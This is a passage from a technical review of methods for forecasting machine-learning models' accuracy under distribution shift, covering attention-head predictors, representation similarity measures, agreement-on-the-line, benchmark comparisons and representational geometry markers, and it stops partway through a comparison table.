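All the models reached at least 99% in-distribution accuracy. On the out-of-distribution test, 66 models accepted every string, as the counting rule requires. Only three rejected every string, though 28 rejected at least 90% of them. With all other settings fixed, changing the initial weights or the order of the training data could change out-of-distribution accuracy by more than 90 points.

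Eighteen one-layer models showed a third kind of behaviour, which the task had not been designed to allow. They judged OOD strings by their first symbol alone. This rule fails on many training strings, so the models must have used something else in distribution. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. An assessor who listed the rules that fit the training data would not have included this one.

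#### The attention pattern and its success rate

An attention head in a Transformer gives each position in the input a weight, which determines how much information the head takes from that position. Li and colleagues looked at the weights at the end of the string, where the model makes its decision. They called a position a violation if the closing parentheses outnumbered the opening ones at that point. In `())(`, only the third position is a violation. They called a head hierarchical if, on at least 80% of the relevant ID strings, a single threshold separated its weights on violations from its weights on all other positions.

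The researchers predicted that, of the 180 models with two or three layers, those with at least one hierarchical head would reject most OOD strings. This was correct for 96% of the models with such a head. Of the models that rejected most OOD strings, 32% had no hierarchical head, so the prediction missed them.

The researchers also compared this rule with two others on models held out from the analysis. One used general statistics of the attention weights, such as the largest weight, without reference to violations. The other used only the training settings (depth, number of heads and weight decay).

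| Predictor of the nesting rule | AUROC for new models with familiar settings | AUROC for models with a new combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The training settings are the best guide for someone who already knows how similar models behaved. The attention patterns became useful when the settings were new, which is closer to the situation of an assessor with an unfamiliar product. Even then, rankings based on them were wrong for about a quarter of the pairs.

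The result was weaker in a second test, on 79 models trained to form questions as in the experiment by Qin and colleagues. A model was predicted to follow the hierarchical rule if it had an attention head that gave the main clause's auxiliary a weight above 0.2 on at least 80% of ID sentences. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% generalised hierarchically, and these made up 85% of all the models that did so. By these figures, about 53 of the 79 models followed the hierarchical rule, so guessing "hierarchical" every time would have been right for 67% of models, compared with about 72% for the attention pattern.

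#### A predictive pattern need not be a cause

Li and colleagues then tested whether the hierarchical heads caused the behaviour that those heads predicted. They made every head spread its attention evenly over the input, which removed the hierarchical pattern but left the rest of the network intact.

The effect of removing the pattern depended on the type of head. Some heads always gave more weight to violations. Removing the pattern in models with these heads lowered OOD accuracy, as one would expect if the models were using it. Other heads switched between violations and non-violations depending on how the string ended. Models with these heads also tended to follow the nesting rule, but they followed it more closely when the pattern was removed, so the pattern predicted rule-following even though it interfered with it.

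This contrast holds when the heads are classified by their behaviour on OOD strings. A quarter of the heads classified as switching on ID strings changed type on OOD strings, and removing attention from models with either ID type tended to lower OOD accuracy. For the question-forming models, removing the predictive pattern had almost no effect.

Evening out the attention lowered ID accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ID and OOD accuracy were only weakly correlated (0.24). A component can therefore look unimportant in an ID test and still matter on a new distribution.

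A pattern that only correlates with a rule can still be used for forecasting, but the correlation may disappear when developers change how they train their models. An assessor would therefore need to recheck it for each new family of models.

### Three ways to compare representations

The attention test required the researchers to know the competing rules. A more general approach is to compare the representations of two copies and assume that copies with similar representations will behave similarly. Subtracting one set of activations from the other is not enough, because two networks can store the same information in a different order or along rotated axes.

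Suppose the matrices A and B hold two networks' activations at a given layer, with one row for each neuron and one column for each of n inputs. Researchers centre both matrices and scale each so that its squared entries sum to 1. They can then compare the matrices using one of three distances.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether the same pairs of inputs are similar in both networks. In its linear form, the distance is

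1 − ‖ABᵀ‖² / (‖AAᵀ‖ · ‖BBᵀ‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of neurons in each network such that the two sums are as correlated as possible. It then finds the next pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The simplest distance is 1 minus the average of these correlations. A version called PWCCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations.

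Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates A to fit B as closely as possible and measures what remains:

minimum over rotations R of ‖B − RA‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2‖ABᵀ‖_*,

where ‖·‖_* is the sum of the singular values. (R may also include a reflection.) With the scaling above, the distance lies between 0 and 2.

These distances can differ widely for the same change. Suppose a representation has 21 uncorrelated directions, one with 80% of the variance and 20 with 1% each. Deleting the 20 small directions gives a distance between the old and new representations of 0.95 by simple CCA, 0.21 by Procrustes and 0.002 by CKA. If the small directions instead shrink by a factor of 100, the CCA distance is zero, because CCA ignores scale, while the other two distances hardly change. CKA can therefore miss the loss of many small features, and CCA can overweight directions that contain mostly noise.

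Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found problems with two similarity measures, PWCCA and CKA, when they tested them on BERT. Under PWCCA, the seventh layer of one copy was further from the seventh layer of a copy with a different seed than from any other layer of its own network. Under CKA, the researchers had to delete 97% of the directions in the last layer, starting with the smallest, before its distance from the original layer exceeded the normal difference between seeds. By then, a linear probe's accuracy at classifying sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%.

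### Do different representations mean different OOD accuracy?

Ding and colleagues then tested whether the distances were related to differences in behaviour. They chose the copy with the highest OOD accuracy in a set as the reference. For every other copy, they calculated how far its representations of ID inputs were from the reference's, and how much lower its OOD accuracy was. They reported the rank correlation between the two, averaged over layers.

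Ding and colleagues' first set of models consisted of 100 copies of BERT that shared their pre-training but were fine-tuned with different seeds to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The OOD test used pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the words are the same but the second sentence does not follow from the first. Accuracy on this test ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The second set contained 100 smaller BERT models, one for each combination of ten pre-training seeds and ten fine-tuning seeds, and the third contained 100 image classifiers trained from scratch.

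| OOD test | Procrustes (Spearman's rho) | CKA (Spearman's rho) | PWCCA (Spearman's rho) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, different meaning | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Challenge set: antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Challenge set: numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Challenge set: 19 image corruptions | 0.06 | 0.04 | Not available |

The first row shows that representations of ordinary ID sentences can contain information about OOD accuracy. But on the challenge set, none of the measures had a large correlation, and most correlations were close to zero. Ding and colleagues suggest this may be because OOD accuracy varied too little between these copies, or because differences in pre-training and fine-tuning are harder to account for together.

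The researchers needed labelled OOD data to find the best copy, so even the first result is not a source-only forecast. Measuring distance from a mediocre copy also wouldn't show whether a distant copy was better or worse. The method might help someone who already has a model that works well on the target and wants to know which retrained versions are likely to differ from it.

#### Combining the layers

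In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) introduced AD-CKA (AD stands for alternating diffusion), a measure that compares whole networks instead of single layers. For each layer, they start with the n × n matrix of similarities between inputs, centre it, multiply it by a constant and add 1/n to every entry. Each row of the result sums to 1, and the constant is small enough that no entry is negative, so the entries can serve as probabilities of stepping from one input to another.

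Multiplying the matrices for successive layers describes a random walk that takes one step per layer. Two inputs are strongly linked in the result if a chain of similar inputs connects them through the layers. This should preserve similarities that persist through the network and weaken those that appear in only one layer. AD-CKA then applies CKA to the combined matrices of two networks.

On the language part of the challenge set, AD-CKA had a correlation of 0.41 for antonyms and 0.20 for numerical reasoning, compared with 0.24 and 0.12 for the best earlier measures. (The paper labels these figures as Kendall's tau, but its values for the earlier measures match the Spearman correlations reported by Ding and colleagues.) AD-CKA's correlations account for only about 17% of the variation in ranks for antonyms and 4% for numerical reasoning.

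Some of the gain may come from how the layers are combined. AD-CKA uses all eight layers at once, whereas the earlier figures are averages of eight separate correlations, which may include uninformative layers. A fairer comparison would combine the layers' CKA distances into a single score before computing the correlation.

The measure was also inconsistent on a second benchmark, which tests whether representations reflect differences in accuracy on a model's own task. On a sentiment task, AD-CKA's correlation with differences in accuracy between copies of the same model was 0.43 for BERT and 0.58 for SmolLM2, a newer language model. On the sentence-inference task used to fine-tune the challenge-set models, the correlations were −0.09 and 0.02 respectively. Khandait and Gerken also used different layers for different architectures and tests on this benchmark. An assessor would have to choose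 the layers without knowing which would work best.

### From toy tasks to deployed models

The earlier argument that source-only measures cannot rule out failure used targets with reversed labels, which may seem artificial. The seed experiments show that ordinary training also produces models with the same ID accuracy but different OOD behaviour. Any measure that uses only the training data, the architecture and ID accuracy gives the same forecast for all of them. One counterexample, from a model of any size, is enough to show that equal ID accuracy does not guarantee equal OOD accuracy.

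The size of the effect is harder to generalize. In the grammar and parentheses tasks, the two rules give different answers on every OOD example, so learning the wrong one can reduce accuracy from 100% to 0%. If two rules gave different answers for only 5% of a hospital's new patients and were both correct for the rest, a model that learned the wrong one would lose 5 percentage points of accuracy. A similarly small share of such cases could be one reason the image classifiers varied by a few points at most, although D'Amour and colleagues did not identify competing rules in them.

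The prediction methods are even harder to transfer to deployed models. The parentheses models had at most about 153,000 parameters, and the researchers knew what counted as a violation and where the model made its decision. Li and colleagues expect individual heads to matter less in larger models, and useful patterns to be harder to recognise when nobody knows the possible rules in advance. They also had hundreds of models whose OOD behaviour they could measure, while an assessor often has only one finished product.

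The correlation between Procrustes distance and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.55 in one set of BERT models and 0.07 in another, although both sets had learned the same sentence-inference task. Evidence that a predictor works on one set of models therefore justifies testing it on another, but not yet relying on it.

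## Correlations that need unlabelled data from the new distribution

An assessor with unlabelled scans from a new hospital can measure how stable a trained model's outputs are on them, either by altering each scan and checking whether the output changes or by comparing the model's outputs with those of separately trained models. Researchers have used both measurements to estimate accuracy on new data. Unlabelled data alone cannot determine that accuracy, so each estimate relies on a correlation observed in earlier models and datasets.

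### Labelling altered copies of each input

Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, computed neighbourhood smoothness, which later papers call neighbourhood invariance, from ten altered copies of each input. If a model labels seven copies of a photograph "cat", two "dog" and one "fox", the smoothness for that photograph is 0.7. The model's score is the average over all target inputs. The calculation doesn't use the correct label, so a model that labels all ten copies "dog" scores 1 on that photograph even if it shows a cat.

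They tested 3,222 models on more than 100 pairs of training and test domains. The tasks were classifying small images, predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, a model trained on reviews of one kind of product predicted ratings for another kind.

For comparison, they used average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed in the same 2022 paper as their impossibility result. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen label. ATC sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals the source error rate, then estimates target accuracy as the share of target inputs above it. Suppose a model gets 5% of source images wrong, and 5% of source images have confidence below 0.6. If 18% of target images also fall below 0.6, the estimated target accuracy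 is 82%.

| Task and models | Kendall's tau: smoothness / ATC | R-squared: smoothness / ATC | Mean error in points: smoothness / ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, convolutional networks | 0.750 / 0.542 | 0.892 / 0.629 | 3.97 / 4.38 |
| Reviews, convolutional networks | 0.677 / 0.507 | 0.662 / 0.528 | 1.93 / 3.76 |
| Reviews, RoBERTa | 0.832 / 0.698 | 0.972 / 0.863 | 1.29 / 3.54 |
| Sentence pairs, convolutional networks | 0.581 / 0.433 | 0.577 / 0.382 | 2.04 / 3.57 |
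| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | 0.789 / 0.570 | 0.941 / 0.718 | 1.26 / 2.21 |

RoBERTa is a pre-trained language model. Each row gives the result for the kind of alteration with the highest tau. A tau of 0.75 means that ranking the models by smoothness put about 87% of pairs in the right order.

The last two columns make smoothness look better than it is. Ng and colleagues converted smoothness into an accuracy estimate by fitting a line to other models' smoothness and accuracy on the same target data, which requires target labels. ATC's estimates used no target labels, so only the tau column compares the two methods on equal terms.

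The choice of alteration also mattered. For images, tau was 0.75 with RandAugment, which applies random combinations of standard image changes, but only about 0.2 when the copies were flipped and cropped or had patches erased. An assessor without target labels could not have checked which alteration worked. Ranking was also easier because the models varied widely in accuracy. For most experiments, the researchers had to train some models on partly random labels to get a wide enough range, and a buyer's shortlist would probably vary much less.

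Smoothness was less useful on specialised text. On sentence pairs from clinical notes, a version of tau that compares models from different training domains ranged from 0.08 to 0.25 across the alterations for the convolutional networks. For RoBERTa it was about 0.5 with the three more sophisticated alterations, but 0.01 with random word replacement.

### Adding confidence

A majority vote gives a hesitant answer the same weight as a firm one. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, proposed effective invariance (EI), which takes confidence into account. For an image and one altered copy,

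EI = √(p · p′) if both get the same label, and 0 otherwise,

where p and p′ are the model's confidence in its two answers. If a model labels a photograph "cat" with a confidence of 0.9 and a rotated copy "cat" with a confidence of 0.4, EI is 0.6. If it labels the copy "dog", EI is 0 whatever the confidence.

They calculated average EI for 150 ImageNet models, using copies rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees and, separately, copies in greyscale. On ImageNet and several shifted variants, rotation EI had a Pearson correlation above 0.915 with accuracy, after a transformation that stretches the ends of the accuracy scale. Spearman's rho was above 0.875. For greyscale EI, both correlations were above 0.82.

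Confidence made a large difference. An older measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares all the probabilities a model assigns to the labels for the two images. It can rate a model as stable when both sets of probabilities are nearly flat, even if the top labels differ. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.86 on one of four test sets and between −0.30 and 0.13 on the other three (a negative correlation is expected because low divergence means high stability). EI's correlation with accuracy was at least 0.91 on all four.

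The correlation was weaker (Spearman's rho between 0.70 and 0.86) on two very hard test sets, where 83 of the 150 models were less than 20% accurate. Most models trained only on ImageNet formed a scattered cluster at low accuracy, while models trained on more data followed a clearer trend. EI may therefore be better at separating these two groups than at ranking the models trained only on ImageNet.

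Users will rarely give these models upside-down photographs, so rotation EI probably predicts accuracy because it reflects a model's general quality. Source accuracy also reflects general quality and is easier to measure.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, measured source and target accuracy for more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to vision transformers. On many datasets, the points fell close to a straight line after a probit transformation:

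Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, so the transformation turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 97.7% into about 2. R-squared was 0.996 for ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in the same way as ImageNet's, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing the architecture, amount of training data or training duration moved models along the line but usually not off it.

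This is compatible with the seed experiments, in which source accuracy barely predicted which copy would do better under a shift. A line fitted to models with accuracies from 30% to 95% can have an R-squared of 0.99 and still fail to rank two models whose source accuracies differ by 0.1 percentage points.

Under some shifts, models' accuracies on the original and new distributions are not linearly related. Camelyon17 contains images of breast tissue from several hospitals, with one hospital held out for testing. Among models that were 95% accurate on the source hospitals, accuracy at the held-out hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove this variation. Adding Gaussian noise to small photographs also disrupted the linear relationship, but adding artificial fog did not.

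Even where the line exists, an assessor needs its slope a and intercept b to estimate accuracy. Fitting them directly requires labelled target data.

### Agreement on the line

Agreement between two models is the share of inputs to which they give the same label, so measuring it requires no correct labels. The simplest method uses the agreement rate as the accuracy estimate. This often works on source data for copies trained with different seeds, but it can fail badly after a shift. The ResNet-50 copies in the earlier ObjectNet test agreed on about half of the images but were about 26% accurate.

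Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a better use for agreement. They plotted target agreement against source agreement for pairs of neural networks, using the same probit scale, and observed three regularities:

- Where accuracy followed a line closely (R-squared of at least 0.95), agreement did too.
- The two lines then had almost the same slope and intercept.
- Where accuracy followed a line only weakly (R-squared of at most 0.75), so did agreement.

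For CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected set of small photographs, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.842 and an intercept of −0.216. The agreement line had a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. These regularities are empirical. For other kinds of model, such as random forests, the two lines did not match.

An assessor can use the agreement line in place of the missing accuracy line:

1. Collect several models for the task and measure each one's accuracy on labelled source data.
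2. Measure how often each pair agrees on source inputs and on target inputs.
3. Apply the probit transformation to the agreement rates and fit a line.
4. Stop if the fit is poor, because accuracy is then unlikely to follow a line either.
5. Otherwise, put each model's source accuracy into the fitted line and convert the result back to a percentage.

With the agreement line for CIFAR-10.1, a model that is 95% accurate on the source has an estimated target accuracy of

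Φ(0.857 · 1.645 − 0.205) = Φ(1.205) ≈ 88.6%.

The true accuracy line gives 87.9%. The Camelyon17 agreement line would give 76% for every model with 95% source accuracy, even though these models' actual accuracy on the new distribution ranged from 50% to 95%. Step 4 would have prevented this mistake, since the R-squared for agreement was only 0.23.

A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often each particular model agrees with the others on the target. For models h and h′, the average of their transformed target accuracies should be

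Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a · [average of Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(source agreement)].

Suppose two models are each 95% accurate on the source and agree on 93% of source inputs and 85% of target inputs. With a slope of 0.857, the formula estimates their target accuracy as Φ(1.18), or about 88%. Each pair of models gives one equation, so three models, which form three pairs, are enough to solve for each model's accuracy.

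| Target | ALine-D: mean error in points | ATC | Average confidence | Agreement rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.21 | 4.51 | 5.98 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.06 | 1.14 | 66.2 | 6.70 |
| Satellite images | 1.30 | 1.53 | 2.89 | 8.99 |
| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 11.93 | 13.30 | 6.79 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 4.95 | 12.12 | 4.46 | 7.35 |

Average confidence estimates a model's accuracy as its mean confidence on target inputs. ATC was about as good as ALine-D on the first three targets, but less accurate for weak models. Neither method did well on the last two, where agreement did not follow a line. ALine-D has the practical advantage that users can detect such cases from the poor linear fit.

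Someone with only one finished model cannot use this method unless the vendor supplies more. Versions saved during a single training run may be enough. With these, the mean error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNet-V2.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

A foundation model is a large model pre-trained on broad data. Developers often fine-tune it briefly for a particular task. Copies fine-tuned from the same model may make many of the same mistakes and so agree too often on target inputs. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests three ways of making the copies differ: starting the final linear layer (the head) from different random weights, changing the order of the training data, and training each copy on a different random 10% of the data.

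| Source of differences between copies | Corrupted small photographs | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 14.64% | 6.34% | 3.48% | 11.70% |
| Data order | 37.01% | 10.30% | 9.59% | 15.40% |
| Data subsets | 35.85% | 16.21% | 13.94% | 15.50% |

The figures are average errors as percentages of the true score, so an error of 10% on a true accuracy of 60% is 6 points. Only random heads reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two methods, copies agreed almost as often on the target as on the source, so the agreement line underestimated the loss of accuracy. The difference between random heads and the other methods was largest when the researchers trained only the head. It was smaller when they updated the whole network, because the copies could then diverge more.

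Combining different foundation models also worked for language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families, and all followed the same accuracy line despite differences in their pre-training data. On the Reddit questions, ALine-D had an error of 3.6%, compared with 19.1% for ATC. On ImageNet-V2, where the collection consisted of linear classifiers on the image model CLIP, ATC had an error of 3.0%, compared with 8.4% for ALine-D. These comparisons exclude shifts where the agreement line had an R-squared of 0.95 or less.

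The method did not reliably predict the performance of pre-trained models used without fine-tuning. This is a serious limitation because many people now use language models this way, by writing a prompt. The main language tests used models with at most about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers left long-form writing to future work.

### When the correlations mislead

#### Noisy labels can reverse the line

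Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found conditions under which models with higher source accuracy do worse on the target. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region of the world was a shortcut for the label, and corrupted each training label with 50% probability. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, source and target accuracy were negatively correlated. The correlation was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when the networks did not fully fit the noisy labels.

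Their explanation is that a model can memorise a wrong label by giving small weights to many nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. These weights may do little harm on the source distribution, but their effects add up when a shift moves all the features in an unfavourable direction.

Suppose a linear classifier gives a weight of 0.1 to each of k nuisance features. The shift moves each feature against the correct answer by 0.5 on average, with independent normal variation of standard deviation 1. The classifier's score then falls by 0.05k on average. If an example's original score was 2 and a score below zero is an error, the chance of an error is at least 22% for k = 50 and at least 99% for k = 100, according to the theorem by Sanyal and colleagues. More training data can make this worse because it contains more wrong labels to memorise.

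A 50% corruption rate is extreme, and on coloured digits the correlation stayed positive at low noise levels. The result is mainly a concern for models trained until they fit a noisy dataset perfectly.

#### A line can also be misleading

Some models collapse during training and give every input the same label. If 90% of source cases and 85% of target cases are negative, a model that always answers "negative" looks good on both distributions, with accuracies of 90% and 85%. Two such models also always agree. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) found this problem in classifiers trained on text embeddings (a language model's representations of text). The collapsed classifiers created an apparent line between source and target accuracy that was useless for prediction. Plotting F1 scores, which give less credit for always choosing the common class, solved only part of the problem.

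Even when average target accuracy rises in line with source accuracy, the relation can be reversed for a group within the target data. Suppose one model is 80% accurate on nine-tenths of the target data and 60% accurate on the rest, while a second is 90% and 40% accurate. The second model has higher overall accuracy, 85% compared with 78%, but is much worse on the smaller group. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found groups of related examples in widely used benchmarks for which accuracy-on-the-line does not hold. Their method, OODSelect, looks for target examples that the models with the best source accuracy tend to get wrong. According to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers separated these from examples that are simply hard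 to classify. OODSelect needs target labels, so it can reveal a misleading average once labels are available but cannot correct an estimate made without them.

The choice of benchmarks may also explain why the line appears so often. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular test sets lack harmful changes in shortcut features. If so, a correlation on those test sets is weak evidence about a deployment where a shortcut stops working.

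#### Models that share a shortcut

The shortcut classifier in the earlier example was 10% accurate on the target, but using its average confidence as the accuracy estimate would give 95%. Two copies of it would agree on every target input, and neighbourhood smoothness would be 1 if the alterations left the shortcut intact. All three measures use only the model's own answers, or those of models with the same flaw.

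Differences between models help only if some of the models have learned something other than a shortcut that works on the training data. Randomly initialised heads made fine-tuned copies of a model less alike, but they can't be expected to remove such a shortcut.

### How the methods perform in recent tests

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive comparison, covering 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. It tested ten ways of predicting performance from unlabelled target data and measured how well each method ranked the models. Many earlier tests compared models with the same architecture and reported correlations above 0.95. *ODP-Bench* mixes architectures, which makes ranking harder and is closer to a real choice between products.

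The four best methods overall were agreement-on-the-line, ATC, neighbourhood invariance and COTT. COTT matches the model's predictions on the target to the label frequencies in the source and then applies a threshold. The table gives Spearman's rho for selected datasets.

| Target | Agreement-on-the-line | ATC | Neighbourhood invariance | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted small photographs (CIFAR-10-C) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
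| ImageNet-V2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Unusual views of objects (ObjectNet) | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Satellite images | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Tissue from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | −0.64 | 0.30 | −0.51 | 0.67 |
| Birds on an unusual background (Waterbirds) | 0.47 | 0.22 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women (CheXpert) | −0.53 | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.85 |

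Yu and colleagues call a method effective on a dataset if rho is above 0.7. By that standard, agreement-on-the-line was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, ATC on 19 and COTT on 18. Neighbourhood invariance, which they did not apply to text, was effective on 15 of the 27 image datasets. The methods did best on artificial corruptions, which earlier papers had used most often. On the new hospital's tissue and the chest X-rays, agreement and neighbourhood invariance tended to rank the worse models higher.

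The last two rows of the table come from tests of subpopulation shift, in which the target is a group that breaks a shortcut. Yu and colleagues suggest that models were too confident about these groups. Each group also contains only one correct label, which probably explains the strongly negative figures for COTT. A perfect model would label every X-ray in the group "ill", and those predictions would be very different from the label frequencies in the source. A target with only one class is not enough to make agreement fail, since its correlations were between 0.68 and 0.92 when the researchers tested single categories of pictures without a strong shortcut.

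The ten methods don't include source accuracy itself. On targets such as ImageNet-V2, where models' source and target accuracies fall close to a line, source accuracy would also rank models well, so a rho of 0.99 there doesn't show that a method adds anything to it.

#### Errors in percentage points

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, measured the error of the estimates on 18 sets of image tests. The raw agreement rate had the highest average error, at 14.9 points, compared with 12.3 for average confidence, about 8.5 for ATC and 6.7 for COTT. The comparison did not include ALine-D.

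Their own method, FRAP, addresses shared mistakes by using predictions from an outside foundation model, such as CLIP. It rescales the confidence of these predictions to resemble that of the tested model, then averages the two models' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident one. This average stands in for the correct label, and FRAP scores how closely the tested model's predictions match it. As in ATC, a threshold set on labelled source data turns the scores into an error rate.

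With CLIP, FRAP had an average error of 6.5 points, only slightly better than COTT, and was the best method on 6 of the 18 sets. The outside model helped greatly on naturally shifted versions of CIFAR-10, where FRAP's error was 2.1 points compared with 7.0 for the best existing method. On handwritten digits, FRAP did much worse than average confidence, with an error of 12.4 points compared with 2.0. When Li and colleagues replaced the outside model with random predictions, FRAP's average error rose to 8.1 points, still slightly below ATC's, so much of its average performance does not depend on outside knowledge.

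Both recent comparisons test classifiers, mostly of images. Typical networks are ResNet-50, DenseNet121 and ViT-B/16, which are far smaller than the leading models of 2026. In ODP-Bench, most methods ranked models less accurately for ViT-B/16 than for the smaller ResNet-50, though ATC was an exception. These results do not establish how well any of the methods would work for current language models that write long answers or carry out tasks.

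#### Comparison with labelling a few cases

If a model is 70% accurate, labelling about 31 randomly chosen target cases estimates its accuracy with an average error of 6.5 points, the same as FRAP's. The labelled sample also gives a valid margin of error, even if the model relies on a shortcut that fails on the target data.

*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) states that, in general, estimating accuracy to within α with failure probability δ takes a number of labelled cases proportional to ln(1/δ)/α², whatever the model or distribution. The paper also explains why unlabelled cases cannot always replace labelled ones. If a learner picks at random among the rules that fit its training labels, its answers to new inputs carry no information about which rule is correct.

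Accuracy estimates made without labels are more useful where agreement between models follows a line closely. ALine-D's average error on CIFAR-10.1 was 1.11 percentage points. Matching that error for a model that is 88% accurate would take about 550 labelled cases.

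## Correlations from the geometry of training-distribution representations

The estimates in the previous section all require inputs from the target distribution. Several recent studies instead try to predict out-of-distribution behaviour from the geometry of the source representations alone, such as how tightly the inputs of each class cluster and in how many directions they vary.

Most of these measures describe the shape of a representation without perturbing anything, so they do not strictly measure stability, unlike Shesha, which scores how stable the distances between representations are. But the shape of a representation could affect how it responds to a shift.

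### Dimension, radius and utility

Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, compare their approach to using cholesterol to predict heart disease before anyone had worked out the mechanism. They run labelled source images through a trained classifier and record each image's representation just before the final linear layer. The representations of each class form a cloud of points.

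The final layer can classify every image correctly only if flat boundaries separate the clouds. To measure how easily this happens, one can project the clouds onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions and check whether a flat boundary still separates them. N_crit is the smallest number of dimensions at which this works at least half the time, so a low N_crit means that the classes are easy to separate. It depends on three properties of the clouds:

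N_crit = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²)).

P is the number of clouds. The effective dimension D is roughly the number of directions in which a cloud varies, and the effective radius R is the size of a cloud relative to its centre's distance from the origin. The utility Ψ lies between 0 and 1. It falls when the clouds shrink without becoming easier to separate, and approaches 0 if each cloud collapses to a point. D, R and Ψ all give more weight to the points that matter most for separating the clouds.

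With two clouds, a D of 10, an R of 1 and a Ψ of 0.9, N_crit is about 11.1. Reducing D to 8 lowers it to 8.9. Squeezing each class into fewer directions therefore makes the training classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues' main finding is that this squeezing also tends to make the representation less useful for new classes.

### The CIFAR-10 sweep

The researchers trained several kinds of image network on CIFAR-10, including ResNet and VGG. For each architecture, they tried two optimisers, four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay and three random seeds. Every network was more than 99% accurate on its training images and 88% to 95% accurate on in-distribution test images. They then trained linear probes on the networks' representations to recognise the classes of CIFAR-100, none of which appear in CIFAR-10. Some tests used shrunken ImageNet photographs instead.

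Networks with similar ID accuracy could differ greatly in probe accuracy. ID accuracy and simple statistics, such as the share of active neurons, correlated only weakly and inconsistently with probe accuracy. Effective dimension and utility correlated strongly with it across architectures, network sizes and optimisers, with lower values tending to accompany lower probe accuracy.

Chou and colleagues also tested three older measures:

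- The participation ratio estimates a cloud's dimension as (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …), where the λs are the variances along its principal axes. Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 1.5. It predicted probe accuracy well in every setting.
- Numerical rank counts the directions in which a cloud's variance is at least a thousandth of its largest variance. It did well in most settings but not all, and one exception was the network VGG-19 with one of the optimisers.
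- NC1 compares the variation within classes with the variation between them. A low value indicates neural collapse, in which the representations of each class shrink towards a single point late in training. It was a less consistent predictor.

Untrained networks have very high-dimensional clouds but generalise poorly, so high dimension alone is not a good sign, and the markers only make sense for comparing trained networks with similar ID accuracy. It is also unclear from the sweep how much the geometry improves prediction beyond the training settings. Learning rate and weight decay can affect both the clouds and the probes, and in the earlier parentheses experiment the training settings alone were a better predictor than attention patterns for familiar kinds of model.

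### Choosing between published ImageNet models

A more practical test used 20 architectures from the public library of PyTorch, a software framework for neural networks. Each architecture comes with an older and a newer set of trained weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet, so someone choosing by ID accuracy would pick them every time. Chou and colleagues predicted that the weights with higher effective dimension and utility would transfer better, and made no prediction unless both differences exceeded their margins of error. They then trained probes for nine other tasks, such as recognising flowers, aircraft and skin lesions.

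The markers' predictions were correct in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73%. Chou and colleagues write that they had predictions for 15 architectures, but their table lists 14, which at nine comparisons each gives 126. They report a 37% success rate for ID accuracy, which equals 67 out of 180 and so appears to cover all 20 architectures. On the 126 comparisons with marker predictions, the accuracies in the table imply a success rate of only 32% for ID accuracy.

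However, always choosing the older weights would have worked almost as well as the markers:

| Architectures | Correct calls: markers | Correct calls: always the older weights | Correct calls: ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
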